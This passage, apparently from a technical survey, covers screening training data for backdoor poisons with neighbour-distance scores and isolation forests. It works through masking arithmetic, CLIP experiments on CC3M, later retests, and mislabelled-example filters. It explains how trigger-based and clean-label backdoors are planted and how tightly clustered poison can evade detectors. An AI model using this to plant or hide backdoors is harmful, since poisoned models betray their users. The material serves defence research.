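The reference set is the set of points the program searches for neighbours. It can be the whole corpus, but a narrower set may reveal different anomalies. Suppose pictures of bridges sit at 0 to 9 and pictures of piers at 40 to 49, and the bridge at 5 is labelled "pier". Its third-nearest neighbour is 2 units away in the whole corpus, but 37 units away among the pictures labelled "pier".

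Searching for neighbours within a class requires labels and more than k examples in each class, because a point in a smaller class has no k-th neighbour. Image–caption data have no classes, so Huang and colleagues instead compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 image–caption pairs, using the embeddings of both the images and the captions as possible neighbours.

Searching for neighbours within a random batch also changes the meaning of k. The dataset had about 2.3 million pairs, and a batch contained roughly one in 1,100 of them, so the 16th nearest neighbour in a batch is about as far away as the 18,000th in the full dataset. A tight group of 2,000 poisoned examples would contribute only about two members to a typical batch. Each one's 16th neighbour would then come from outside the group, which may make the example look isolated. The same is true of 2,000 legitimate pictures of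 a rare subject.

*Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers* (2026) proposes building reference sets from the data's structure. The method divides n points into small groups of similar points, and typically stops adding to a group once it has about √n members. It scores each group as well as each point, so it can detect a cluster of outliers as a group.

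### The cost of finding neighbours

Searching for neighbours takes nearly all the computing time. The simplest exact method compares every point with every other, which takes about n² distance calculations for n points. For 2.3 million images that is about 5 trillion calculations, each involving hundreds of numbers or more. Comparing each image with 2,048 others takes about 5 billion, roughly a thousandth as many.

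Working in batches on four data-centre GPUs, Huang and colleagues needed about 0.2 hours each for the k-th neighbour distance, SLOF and DAO, and 0.3 hours for an isolation forest. Training the model that produced the embeddings took about 100 GPU-hours, over a hundred times the GPU time of any one neighbour score.

A spatial index can speed up exact search by grouping nearby points into boxes, so that the program can skip any box too far away to contain a neighbour. Breunig and colleagues found that with 2 or 5 features, computing time grew almost in proportion to the number of points, but the advantage faded with 10 or 20 features, which is far fewer than embeddings have.

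Ramaswamy and colleagues save time in another way when the user wants only the highest-scoring points. As the program compares a point with more of the others, the k-th smallest distance found so far can only fall or stay the same. Once it drops below the lowest score on the current list of top outliers, the program can stop checking that point. SLOF, LOF and DAO can't use this shortcut so simply, because a point's score also depends on its neighbours' distances.

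Approximate search is not guaranteed to find the true nearest neighbours. One common method links each point to some nearby points, then follows these links towards the point being scored, checking only a small part of the dataset. *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) cites one such system, DiskANN, which was designed to search a billion points on a single machine.

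When approximate search misses a true neighbour, it can only overestimate the k-th neighbour distance. If that distance is the score, approximate search may raise false alarms among clean points, but it can't lower a poisoned example's score. It can lower a density-ratio score, because overestimating the neighbours' distances makes the ratio smaller.

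## When poisoned examples sit close together

Bad points that lie close together can make one another look normal, which is called masking. Bad points can also make good points look anomalous, which is called swamping.

Masking is an old problem in statistics. GraphPad's *The problem of masking* demonstrates it with Grubbs' test, which checks how many standard deviations the most extreme value lies from the mean. The test finds the outlier in a small dataset, but finds none when another point is changed to an outlier too.

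The same thing happens when a second outlier, at 31, is added to the clean points 0 to 9 and an outlier at 30. Before the addition, the outlier at 30 is 2.82 standard deviations above the mean, so the test flags it, since the usual critical value for eleven points is 2.36. The second outlier raises the mean from 6.8 to 8.8 and the standard deviation from 8.2 to 10.5. The most extreme point is then only 2.11 standard deviations from the mean, below the critical value of 2.41 for twelve points, so the test flags nothing.

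A tight group of poisoned examples can cause masking and swamping at once. Suppose the clean points are again 0 to 9, with four poisoned examples at 11.0, 11.1, 11.2 and 11.3, and the score is SLOF with k = 3. The nearest neighbours of the clean point 9 are 8, 7 and 11.0. The third neighbour of 9 is 2 units away, but the third neighbour of 11.0 is only 0.3 units away, so one of the three ratios for 9 is 6.7. Its SLOF rises from 1.5 to 2.9, the highest in the dataset, while no poisoned example scores above 1.33.

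### More outliers beside the one at 30

Isolation forests are also prone to masking, even though they don't use means or standard deviations. For trees that contain every point and have no depth limit, the formula for expected depth shows the effect of adding outliers alongside the one at 30.

| Outliers | Shallowest outlier | Deepest outlier | Clean point 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 3.53 |
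| 30, 31 | 2.29 | 2.35 | 3.56 |
| 30 to 32 | 2.74 | 3.29 | 3.59 |
| 30 to 33 | 3.02 | 3.79 | 3.62 |
| 30 to 34 | 3.23 | 4.24 | 3.65 |

With three outliers, the middle one, at 31, is the deepest. The tree has to separate it from a neighbour on each side, which adds two splits. The large gap adds another 0.95 and the gaps between clean points add 0.34. All three outliers still rank ahead of every clean point.

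With four outliers, the clean point 0 outranks the two in the middle. With five, the ranking from most to least anomalous is 34, 30, 0, 9, 33, 31, 32, followed by the other eight clean points. A reviewer who had time to check only the top five would see three outliers and two clean points. The AUC is 0.88, so the ranking is still useful, but an automatic filter that removed the top five would leave two outliers in the training set.

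Moving the five outliers further away doesn't solve the problem. If they were at 3,000 to 3,004, the middle one would have an expected depth of 4.00, compared with 3.83 for the clean point 0. A single split would almost always separate the group from the clean points, but the tree would still have to separate the five outliers from one another.

### The neighbour distance needs a large enough k

Each member of a group of m outliers has m − 1 others close by. If k is less than m, its k-th nearest neighbour is another member, so its score depends only on the spacing inside the group. Once k reaches m, the k-th neighbour has to be outside the group, and the score jumps. For the five outliers at 30 to 34, the k-th neighbour distances are:

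| k | Outliers (30 to 34) | Clean points (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 21 to 25 | 3 to 5 |
| 9 | 25 to 29 | 5 to 9 |
| 10 | 26 to 30 | 21 to 30 |

The outliers are indistinguishable from the clean points at k = 4 and perfectly separated at k = 5. The separation disappears at k = 10, because each clean point has only nine clean neighbours and its tenth is an outlier. So k has to be at least the size of the poisoned group but smaller than any legitimate group that should look normal. No k meets both conditions if the poisoned group is larger than some of the legitimate ones.

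Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found in 2018 that poisoned examples placed near one another can get past nearest-neighbour filters. Ting, Tan and Liu (2009) had argued in *Mass* that neither distance nor density can accurately rank clustered anomalies. The table supports their claim only for some values of k, but a user who doesn't know how many poisoned examples are clustered together can't tell which ones.

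Other neighbour scores need k to be well above m. At k = 5, only one of an outlier's five nearest neighbours is a clean point, so the outliers' mean distance to their neighbours is between 5.8 and 7.0. This is much closer to the clean maximum of 3 than their k-th neighbour distance is.

SLOF does worse because it compares an outlier mostly with other outliers, whose own neighbour distances are just as long. At k = 5, the outlier at 30 has a SLOF of 1.56, slightly below the 1.58 of the clean point 0. At k = 9, five of the outlier's nine neighbours are clean, and its SLOF is 2.48, compared with 1.38 for point 0.

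### How far away the group has to be

Zheng and colleagues proved how large the gap between a group of outliers and the clean points must be for a detector to rank the whole group first. They again use U and L for the largest and smallest gaps between adjacent points, excluding the gap between the group and the clean points. The ratio κ = U/L and the difference δ = U − L both measure how uneven the spacing is.

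For m outliers at the edge, an isolation forest needs a gap of order m²κ. The mean distance to the k nearest neighbours needs a gap of order kδ, provided that k is much larger than m and much smaller than the number of clean points, n₀. Both results omit a constant factor, so they show how the required gap grows but not its actual size. Doubling the size of the group quadruples the gap that an isolation forest needs. The neighbour score needs only about twice the gap, because k has to roughly double with the group.

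The m² comes from the outlier in the middle of the group. Separating it from the members on either side takes roughly 2 ln m splits, and splits among the clean points add about ln(n₀/θ), where θ is the gap in units of the clean spacing. The outermost clean points are at depth about ln n₀. The outlier is therefore shallower than these if 2 ln m + ln(n₀/θ) < ln n₀, which simplifies to θ > m².

For 1,000 clean points and a group of outliers, all spaced one unit apart, the exact formula gives similar numbers. The table shows the smallest whole-number gap at which every outlier ranks ahead of every clean point.

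| Outliers in the group | Isolation forest | k-th neighbour distance, with k from m to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 26 | 6 |
| 11 | 137 | 12 |
| 48 | no gap is large enough | 49 |

The last row shows a limit that is not in the theorem. The term ln(n₀/θ) is a good approximation only while the gap is smaller than the spread of the clean points. Beyond that, moving the group farther away barely reduces its depth, as with the five outliers at 3,000. For evenly spaced points, no gap is enough once the group has more than about 1.5√n₀ members, which is 150 for 10,000 clean points and 1,500 for a million. Zheng and colleagues assume that m is much smaller than n₀, but m also has to be below this limit.

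An isolation forest that fails this test can still be useful. The theorem requires every outlier to outrank every clean point, but a filter can rank most of the group near the top without meeting that standard, as in the five-outlier example.

Zheng and colleagues also calculated depths for several sets of 20 random points. The isolation forest found the small clusters at the edges without any tuning, while the neighbour score could miss a cluster if k was too small. This is weak evidence about poisoned data, because all the points in a set came from the same uniform distribution, and those counted as anomalies had just landed a little apart from the rest.

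The theorems cover data with a single feature, so the m² rule is only a rough guide for embeddings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that upper and lower bounds may be possible for more features, though exact formulas are not. The underlying problem probably carries over, since a tree that has cut a group off from the clean data still has to separate the group's members from one another.

The proofs also assume that every tree contains the whole dataset, which is rarely true in practice.

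### Subsampling thins the group

Liu and colleagues (2012) say that subsampling lets an isolation forest deal effectively with both swamping and masking. How well this works depends on the share of poisoned examples, because that determines how many end up in the same tree.

Suppose a corpus of a million examples contains 250 poisoned ones that form a tight group. A tree built from 256 examples contains on average

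256 × 250 / 1,000,000 = 0.064

of them. About 94% of trees contain none, 6% contain one, and only 0.2% contain two or more. The poisoned examples hardly ever meet in a tree, so they can't mask one another there. If 5% of the corpus is poisoned, the average is 12.8 per tree, and nearly every tree contains a group.

Thinning has a drawback, however, because only the 6% of trees with a poisoned example in their sample can separate a group beyond the edge of the clean data from the outermost clean points. In those trees, the single sampled member is easy to isolate, and the unsampled members follow almost the same path, so the whole group gets a shallow depth.

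To see how much this helps, suppose the clean examples spread uniformly along a line, the poisoned group is very far beyond one end, and the trees have no depth limit. The expected depth is about 5.8 for the group and 6.2 for the outermost clean points. With 100 trees, each average depth is typically off by about 0.2, so clean points at the opposite end could still rank as more anomalous than the group by chance. More trees would make the ranking more reliable.

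At 5% poisoning, many trees contain poisoned examples, but masking returns. On the same line, with 13 poisoned examples in a tree, the gap must be about as wide as the full spread of the clean data for the middle of the group to rank ahead of the outermost clean points. A lone poisoned example in a tree needs a gap only slightly larger than the spacing between the sampled clean points.

One compromise is to choose a subsample size that puts about one poisoned example in each tree. That size is 4,000 for the group of 250 in a million and 20 for 5% poisoning. The default of 256 is too small for the first case and too large for the second. A defender needs to know the share of poisoned examples to choose this size, and rarely does.

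Random reference sets also reduce the number of poisoned examples in a group, but not always enough. At 5% poisoning, a batch of 2,048 contains about 102 poisoned examples, and k has to be at least that large. That count varies from batch to batch, so a k of exactly 102 would fail about half the time.

### One class at a time

Screening each class separately can expose wrong labels, but it also raises the share of poisoned examples in the data being screened. If all 250 poisoned examples are in one class of 5,000, they make up 5% of that class, compared with 0.025% of the corpus. A tree built on 256 examples from the class then contains 12.8 of them on average, instead of 0.064. Keeping the default subsample size can therefore let a group that was too rare to mask itself in the whole corpus do so within its class.

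For the neighbour distance, k has to be at least 250, the size of the poisoned group, whether the reference set is the whole corpus or the whole class. In a class of 5,000, a k that large makes many legitimate subgroups look anomalous.

### Detectors that expect groups

Two years after introducing the isolation forest, Liu, Ting and Zhou returned to this problem in *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (2010), which changed how a tree chooses its splits. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, explain that SCiForest uses sloping cuts, each combining randomly chosen features using random weights. It tries several cuts and keeps the one that leaves the most compact sets of points on its two sides, as measured by their standard deviations.

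With clean points at 0 to 9 and outliers at 30 to 34, the first split of a standard tree falls in the large gap with probability 21/34, or 62%. A rule that minimises the standard deviations on each side would choose the gap every time, because the standard deviation is 13.2 for all fifteen points but only 2.9 for the clean points and 1.4 for the outliers. The first split then separates the outliers from the clean points, but the outliers still share a branch, so isolating each point in a large group still takes more splits than in a small one. The isotree package includes SCiForest (Cortes, 2024, *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection*).

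Cao and colleagues also describe iNNE, which combines nearest neighbours with small subsamples. It draws a ball around each sampled point, with a radius equal to the distance to that point's nearest neighbour in the subsample. A point outside every ball gets the maximum score of 1. For any other point, iNNE finds the smallest ball that contains it and the ball around the nearest neighbour of that ball's centre. The score is 1 minus the neighbour's radius divided by the smallest containing ball's radius. The final score is the average over many subsamples.

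If an iNNE subsample contains only clean points, at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9, an outlier at 31 is outside every ball and scores 1. This improves on an isolation forest, which would give the outlier the same depth as the outermost clean points. If the subsample also contains 30, the ball around 30 has a radius of 21 and the ball around its nearest neighbour, 9, has a radius of 3, so the outlier at 31 scores 1 − 3/21 = 0.86. If the subsample contains both 30 and 32, their balls each have a radius of 2, and the score of 31 drops to 0. Two poisoned examples in a subsample can therefore be enough to mask another completely. About 0.2% of subsamples of 256 would contain at least two if 250 examples in a million were poisoned, but almost all would if 5% were.

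In 2018, Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering, a way to detect backdoors by looking instead for the group of poisoned examples itself. The user trains a network on the suspect data, takes the embeddings of all the examples with a given label, and runs a clustering program that divides them into two groups. If one group is small and clearly separate, it may be the poisoned one, so similarity between poisoned examples helps the defender. But a clean class can also have a small, separate subgroup, and if very few examples are poisoned, the program may split the class by some other difference.

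Tran, Li and Madry proposed spectral signatures in the same year. Their method also works on one label at a time. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. The user removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

Displacing a share ε of the examples from the rest by a distance Δ adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the clean embeddings have a variance of 1 in that direction and 2 in their most variable direction. Spectral signatures will then pick the poisoned direction only if the added variance exceeds 1, which requires a displacement of more than 4.6 if 5% of the examples are poisoned, but more than 63 if 0.025% are. Screening by class therefore makes a group of 250 poisoned examples easier to find with spectral signatures, although it worsens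 masking in an isolation forest that keeps the same subsample size.

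## Poisoned image–caption pairs in a web dataset

The calculations above suggest that random sampling can expose a tight group of poisoned examples if the group is a small share of the data. Huang and colleagues tested this on real images by running both detectors on the same poisoned web dataset.

The experiments used CLIP models, which learn from captioned images. Training pulls each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can classify a picture by comparing it with short captions, one for each category. A backdoor makes any picture that contains the trigger match a caption the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the model puts in the attacker's category, which was "banana" in most of these tests.

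The data were about 2.3 million web image–caption pairs from Conceptual Captions (CC3M). The team tried ten attacks, whose triggers included a small patch, a photo filter and a faint overlaid picture. In the clean-label attack, the patch appeared only on images whose captions already mentioned the target. Poisoned pairs made up 0.01% to 0.1% of the data, or about 230 to 2,300 pairs. For most attacks, the team had searched for the lowest rate that still worked well, so the detectors had to find about as little poison as an effective attack needs.

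For each attack, Huang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on the poisoned data and used it to compute the embeddings. They then scored every image against a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with k = 16 for the neighbour scores and 100 trees for the isolation forest. They tested two image encoders, the part of CLIP that turns a picture into an embedding. These were ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer.

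### How the detectors ranked the poison

The table gives the AUC for two of the attacks and the average over all ten. The last three rows show detectors designed specifically to find backdoors.

| Detector | ResNet-50, patch | ResNet-50, clean-label | ResNet-50, average | ViT-B/16, patch | ViT-B/16, clean-label | ViT-B/16, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.997 | 0.940 | 0.990 | 0.884 | 0.547 | 0.825 |
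| k-th neighbour distance | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.692 | 0.925 |
| SLOF | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.715 | 0.924 |
| DAO | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.994 | 0.953 | 0.708 | 0.915 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 0.972 | 0.487 | 0.934 | 0.084 | 0.503 | 0.622 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.834 | 0.469 | 0.727 | 0.859 | 0.442 | 0.723 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0.279 | 0.635 | 0.541 | 0.292 | 0.578 | 0.445 |

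The two older detectors perform about equally well with ResNet-50. Both do worse with ViT-B/16, and the isolation forest's performance drops more. On the clean-label attack, the isolation forest is close to random guessing.

The local density ratios were slightly better than the plain k-th neighbour distance with ResNet-50, but not with ViT-B/16. On the overlaid-picture trigger, for example, the plain distance had an AUC of 0.997 and DAO only 0.845. A ratio stays low if the clean images nearest to the poison are themselves far apart, which may have happened here. DAO, which corrects for dimension, was not clearly better than SLOF. Local intrinsic dimension alone was an erratic score, with AUCs from 0.13 to 0.99.

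Even with the best of these results, a reviewer would have to look through many clean images to find the poisoned ones. At 0.01% poisoning, about 230 of the 2.3 million images are poisoned. DAO's AUC for the patch is 0.9986 before rounding, so a poisoned image has, on average, about 3,200 clean images ranked above it.

The purpose-built detectors mostly did worse than the older ones. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the network's output, on the theory that a trigger is small and decisive. With ResNet-50, it worked well on most attacks but failed on the clean-label one. Huang and colleagues suggest that it failed there because the captions are genuine and varied, so the model doesn't learn a strong link between the trigger and any one keyword. With ViT-B/16 and the patch trigger, its AUC was 0.084, so it nearly always ranked poisoned images as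 more normal than clean ones. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.916, but a defender has no way of knowing that the ranking should be reversed.

Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples on which the model has an unusually low training loss. In CLIP, the loss on a pair depends partly on which other pairs are in the same training batch, and Huang and colleagues think this noise explains the method's poor results. SafeCLIP, a safer training procedure that separates safe pairs from risky ones, was more consistent across encoders but performed far worse than the neighbour scores on average. The neighbour scores took 15 minutes to compute, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation on the same hardware.

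Weaker backdoors may explain part of the drop with ViT-B/16. The clean-label attack succeeded 95% of the time against ResNet-50 but only 19% of the time against ViT-B/16, and a model that has barely learned a trigger is less likely to give the triggered images unusual embeddings. But backdoor strength can't explain the whole drop. An attack that slightly warps the image succeeded only 12% of the time against ViT-B/16, yet the k-th neighbour distance had an AUC of 0.985 on it. The patch succeeded 99.8% of the time, yet the isolation forest had an AUC of only 0.884 on it.

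Because of this difference, Huang and colleagues suggest screening with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the remaining data. This makes sense given their results, since poison that has little effect on one encoder may have a large effect on another.

### Why a cluster of poisoned images looks isolated

The poisoned images share a trigger, and a model that has learned the trigger gives them similar embeddings. Huang and colleagues describe these embeddings as tightly clustered and far from clean data. In a search of the whole dataset, each poisoned image would have many others close to it and so would not look like an outlier, but a random batch of 2,048 contains only about two images from a group of 2,300.

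Captions also count as possible neighbours, so each poisoned pair in a batch can supply two close neighbours. A batch would still need eight poisoned pairs to hide a poisoned image when k = 16, and roughly one batch in 800 has that many. The isolation forest also benefits from the small number of poisoned images per batch, because even a tree built on the whole batch would hold only about two. At 0.01% poisoning, most batches contain none.

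Most clean images have many similar images in the dataset. A picture of a beach, for example, has thousands, so even a small random sample usually contains some of them.

Huang and colleagues checked this by varying the share of poison within a batch. As the share rose, the k-th neighbour distances of clean images stayed fairly stable, while those of poisoned images fell sharply. Within a tight group, this distance should collapse once the batch contains more than k of the group's members. With k = 16 and a batch of 2,048, that happens at about 0.8% poisoning, or 0.4% if the poisoned captions lie beside the poisoned images. All ten attacks in the main comparison used poisoning rates well below both thresholds.

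This also explains why changing k from 16 to 256 made little difference. At such low poisoning rates, every value in that range is larger than the number of poisoned neighbours in a typical batch, so the test doesn't show what happens when k is too small.

A further experiment is harder to explain this way. Huang and colleagues raised the share of patch-poisoned pairs to as much as 10% and report that the neighbour scores still found them. At 10%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 205 poisoned pairs. If they form a tight group, all the nearest neighbours of a poisoned pair at k = 16 would also be poisoned.

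A larger k could avoid this problem. The largest value Huang and colleagues tested, 256, is more than 205, so it would reach clean images provided that few poisoned captions are among the neighbours. The poisoned images may also be less tightly grouped than they sound. Patched photographs still show different things, and Huang and colleagues observe that the region around the poisoned images is less dense than the regions around clean ones. If poisoned images lie farther from one another than clean images do, they can have larger k-th neighbour distances even when every neighbour is poisoned. A high AUC requires only that the poison ranks above the clean data, so the distances can shrink a good deal before detection fails.

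The second explanation would depend on the trigger and the model. Poisoned images that looked more alike would form a denser group. The 10% experiment used only the patch and did not include the isolation forest, which should have more trouble with a group that large, based on the earlier arithmetic.

### Deleting the top of the ranking

To test whether the ranking was good enough to protect a model, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained a ResNet-50 model from scratch on the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the rates for all but two of the other attacks fell below 1%. The exceptions were the photo filter, which had succeeded 78.7% of the time, and an attack using three triggers with different targets, which had succeeded 74.7%. After filtering, one still succeeded 9.6% of the time and the other 15%.

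DAO ranked the images almost perfectly for the photo filter, with an AUC of 0.996, but some of the backdoor remained even with a generous cut-off. A few poisoned images with ordinary scores have little effect on the AUC, but the model can still learn from them.

A 10% cut deletes about 230,000 pairs. Only about 230 pairs were poisoned in the patch experiment, so at least 99.9% of those deleted were clean. Removing 1%, or 23,000 pairs, was enough to stop the patch attack, and Huang and colleagues say that removing 5% was enough to mitigate the other kinds of trigger. A 10% cut left two backdoors partly working, so "mitigate" must include reducing an attack without eliminating it.

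Deleting 10% of the pairs hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. This is encouraging, but the models were weak. Trained on only 2.3 million pairs, they classified about 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and a stronger model might lose more accuracy. Another possible explanation for the result is that many of the deleted pairs were no use for training.

### Birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ranked the images in CC3M without adding any poison. Some of the top-ranked images were placeholders saying that the image is no longer available. When a photograph disappears from the web, its address may return such a placeholder, which the dataset then pairs with the missing photograph's caption.

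Huang and colleagues also found what looked like an attack, 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. They made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share that was enough to plant the patch backdoor. There is no sign that anyone put them there to do harm, but a model can still learn an association from hundreds of repetitions.

To find out whether models had learned to link a pattern with the cake caption, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (*Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*) used an optimisation method to search for one. They then tested the pattern on a publicly released model trained on CC12M, a larger collection of about 12 million pairs. They added the pattern to every picture in ImageNet's validation set and the cake caption to the list of categories. The model chose the cake caption for 98.8% of the pictures.

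The 98.8% result is good evidence that the model is vulnerable, but weaker evidence that the 798 pictures are the cause. Optimisation can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor, so the evidence that the pictures are the cause is stronger if the same search does much worse on ordinary captions.

The cakes are a useful test of the neighbour scores because nobody chose them to suit an experiment. In a search of the whole dataset with k = 16, each cake would have hundreds of close neighbours and rank among the most normal images. In a search within a batch of 2,048, which contains 0.7 cakes on average, a cake's sixteenth neighbour is almost certainly something else. The same applies to the placeholders, many of which are copies of one another.

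Finds like these also make the AUC figures harder to interpret. When researchers add poison to CC3M, they count everything already there as clean, including the cakes and the placeholders. Ranking a placeholder above a poisoned image therefore lowers a detector's AUC, although a user would want both removed. Some of the thousands of images counted as clean but ranked above the average poisoned one are not false alarms.

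### Training on the suspect data first

The scores use embeddings from a model trained on the suspect data, and training that model takes nearly all the computing time. If the data are poisoned, the model has the backdoor and is good only for screening, so the user has to train a second one.

The method works because the backdoor changes the embeddings, so the screening model has to have learned the backdoor. Using a public CLIP model for the embeddings would avoid the first training run, but a model that has never learned the trigger would probably place a photograph of a harbour with a small patch in the corner close to many clean photographs of harbours.

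This makes the choice of screening model part of the detector, along with k and the batch size. Changing the encoder, with the rest of the scoring unchanged, lowered the isolation forest's average AUC from 0.990 to 0.825. Huang and colleagues repeated the work on CC12M and found consistent results for the neighbour scores, so the method isn't limited to one dataset.

### Retests from 2026

Two later papers include the method in their comparisons. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests DAO on CC3M with 0.5% poisoning, five times the highest rate in Huang and colleagues' main comparison, and reports an average AUC of 0.929 over nine attacks. This would be a valuable check, because at that rate a batch of 2,048 would contain about ten poisoned pairs, close to the point where k = 16 stops being large enough.

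At least four of the nine figures don't look like new measurements. For the patch, the overlaid picture, the warped image and a repeating pattern, the AUCs match to the last digit those that Huang and colleagues published for ViT-B/16, although Chen and colleagues say they used ResNet-50 and the poisoning rate was different.

Two of the four also conflict with other numbers in the same table. Chen and colleagues report that DAO could catch every patch-poisoned pair while flagging only 2.06% of clean ones. Every poisoned pair would then outrank at least 97.9% of the clean pairs, so the AUC would have to be at least 0.979, but the table lists 0.953. For the overlaid picture, the AUC would have to be at least 0.967, but the table lists 0.845.

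In the paper's retraining results, filtering with DAO reduced average attack success from 80.4% to 3.7%, though the most effective remaining attack still succeeded 11.6% of the time. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.9% to 56.1%. This agrees with the earlier filtering experiment and suggests that filtering modestly lowers a stronger model's accuracy. The errors in the other table are a reason not to rely heavily on these results.

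The other paper, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), reports that Huang and colleagues' method almost entirely failed as a baseline. On 100,000 pairs from CC3M, it removed 4.8% of the patch-poisoned pairs and 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than deleting pairs at random. Over 19 attacks on several datasets and types of model, it removed 7.4% of the poison on average. In three of the 19 tests it removed nothing at all, so the cut-off was at fault there, however good or bad the ranking was.

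A ranking with an AUC of 0.998 would put nearly all the poison in its top 5%, so the two sets of results can't both describe the same procedure on similar data. The difference most likely comes from the encoder. Li and colleagues assume a defender who filters before training and has only public encoders. If they ran the baseline under that restriction, the embeddings came from a model that had never learned the trigger, so one would expect the baseline to fail.

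Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They measured how crowded each image's neighbourhood was, again without training on the poisoned data. With a cut-off that flagged 5% of clean images, this measure caught 3% to 7% of the poisoned images in four of five attacks. It caught 75% in the fifth, whose poisoned images came from a single visual neighbourhood and so were unusual before any model had trained on them.

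TraceGuard looks for signs that examples belong together. For each pair, it finds the ten images most similar to the pair's image and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption. It then finds the ten most similar captions and compares their images in the same way. It also looks for phrases that recur among suspicious pairs but are uncommon in the dataset as a whole. These measures expose a group of poisoned examples that share a target phrase, even if each image looks normal.

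Chen and colleagues pick out the 100 pairs whose captions fit their images worst, then search for other captions that resemble those 100. Because poisoned captions tend to be alike, this search can find the less obvious ones.

TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison on average, along with 5.4% of the clean data. But looking for groups has its own weaknesses. On datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several. In a test that varied the amount of poison from one attack, it missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. Random batches should work best at those rates, which suggests that the two approaches could complement each other if the defender can do the extra training run.

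High recall did not always stop the attack either. In one caption-based attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack success rate after retraining was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without any filter. In a separate experiment on the same attack, the success rate was 79% after removing only the poison TraceGuard had detected and 1.6% after removing all the poison.

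## Clean-label poisons and wrong labels

The detectors that found the poisoned image–caption pairs used a model that had learned the backdoor, so the model gave the poisoned pictures unusual embeddings. But a mislabelled picture may have an ordinary embedding, because only its pairing with the label is odd.

Suppose again that pictures of bridges are at 0 to 9 on a line and pictures of piers are at 40 to 49, and that the bridge at 5 is labelled "pier". An isolation forest built on all twenty pictures gives this bridge an expected depth of 5.48. This ties with the pier at 44 for the greatest depth, so the mislabelled picture ranks as one of the two most normal in the dataset.

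One way to use the label is to score each class separately. Among the eleven pictures labelled "pier", the bridge at 5 has an expected depth of 1.23, and the next shallowest picture, the pier at 49, has 3.62. Another way is to find a picture's nearest neighbours in the whole dataset and check whether they share its label. The bridge's three nearest neighbours are all labelled "bridge", whereas the bridge itself is labelled "pier".

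These two methods can disagree. Suppose there is also an unusual but correctly labelled pier at 70. Its third-nearest neighbour within its class is 23 units away, compared with 2 or 3 for most piers, so scoring by class flags it. A vote doesn't, because its nearest neighbours are all piers. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference in terms of probability. An outlier detector run on one class at a time looks for inputs that are unlikely given their label, while a detector of mislabelled examples looks for labels that are unlikely given the input.

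### Scoring each class separately

Paudice and colleagues scored by class in their spam experiment. They compared each new email only with trusted emails that had the same label.

The table compares poisons designed for maximum damage with randomly flipped labels, each equal to 20% of the training set. Without poison, the spam filter's error rate was 11.2%. In both rows, an email's score is its distance to the nearest of 20 randomly drawn trusted emails, and the cut-off keeps 99% of trusted emails.

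| Poisoned examples | Error without screening | Error with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for maximum damage | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Randomly flipped labels | 18.0% | 14.9% |

Screening removed about 95% of the added error in the first row but only 46% in the second, so flipped labels did more damage after screening.

A genuine email relabelled "spam" is no farther from real spam than other genuine emails usually are. In this experiment, each email was a list of 54 yes-or-no entries recording which words it contained, and many genuine emails probably had a spam email nearby. The team also flipped the labels that would most mislead the classifier. Screening had little effect on this attack in the spam data but worked on MNIST, where the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, probably because ones and sevens overlap less than spam and genuine emails do.

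Isolation forests can also run on one class at a time. *AutoDC* (Liu, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2021) did this with embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet, and asked users to check the outliers for wrong labels. In tests on images of Roman numerals, cats and dogs, and parasitic snails, the forest flagged 10% to 15% of the images as unusual, but fewer than 1% had wrong labels.

For the 2,966 Roman numerals, that means checking roughly 300 to 450 images to find about 24 wrong labels, so at most 8% of the flagged images were mislabelled. Nobody checked the other images, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Liu and colleagues treated the remaining outliers as useful edge cases and added altered copies of them to the training set. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, but they did not test how much of the gain came from correcting labels.

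### Letting the neighbours vote

Voting among neighbours is an old way to find wrong labels, and George and colleagues cite a version from 1972. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied it to the embeddings of a neural network. Their filter works as follows:

1. Run every training example through a trained network and take its embedding from the layer just before the output.
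2. Find the example's k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, searching all classes.
3. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
4. Keep the example if its own label is the most common or ties for most common. Otherwise, leave it out of training.

Unlike an anomaly score, this rule gives a yes-or-no answer, so it needs no cut-off. The only setting is k.

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The embeddings of the clean-label poisons lay among those of another class. For example, a poison might look like a frog and be labelled "frog", while its embedding was surrounded by those of aeroplanes. The attacker wanted the trained model to misclassify one particular picture.

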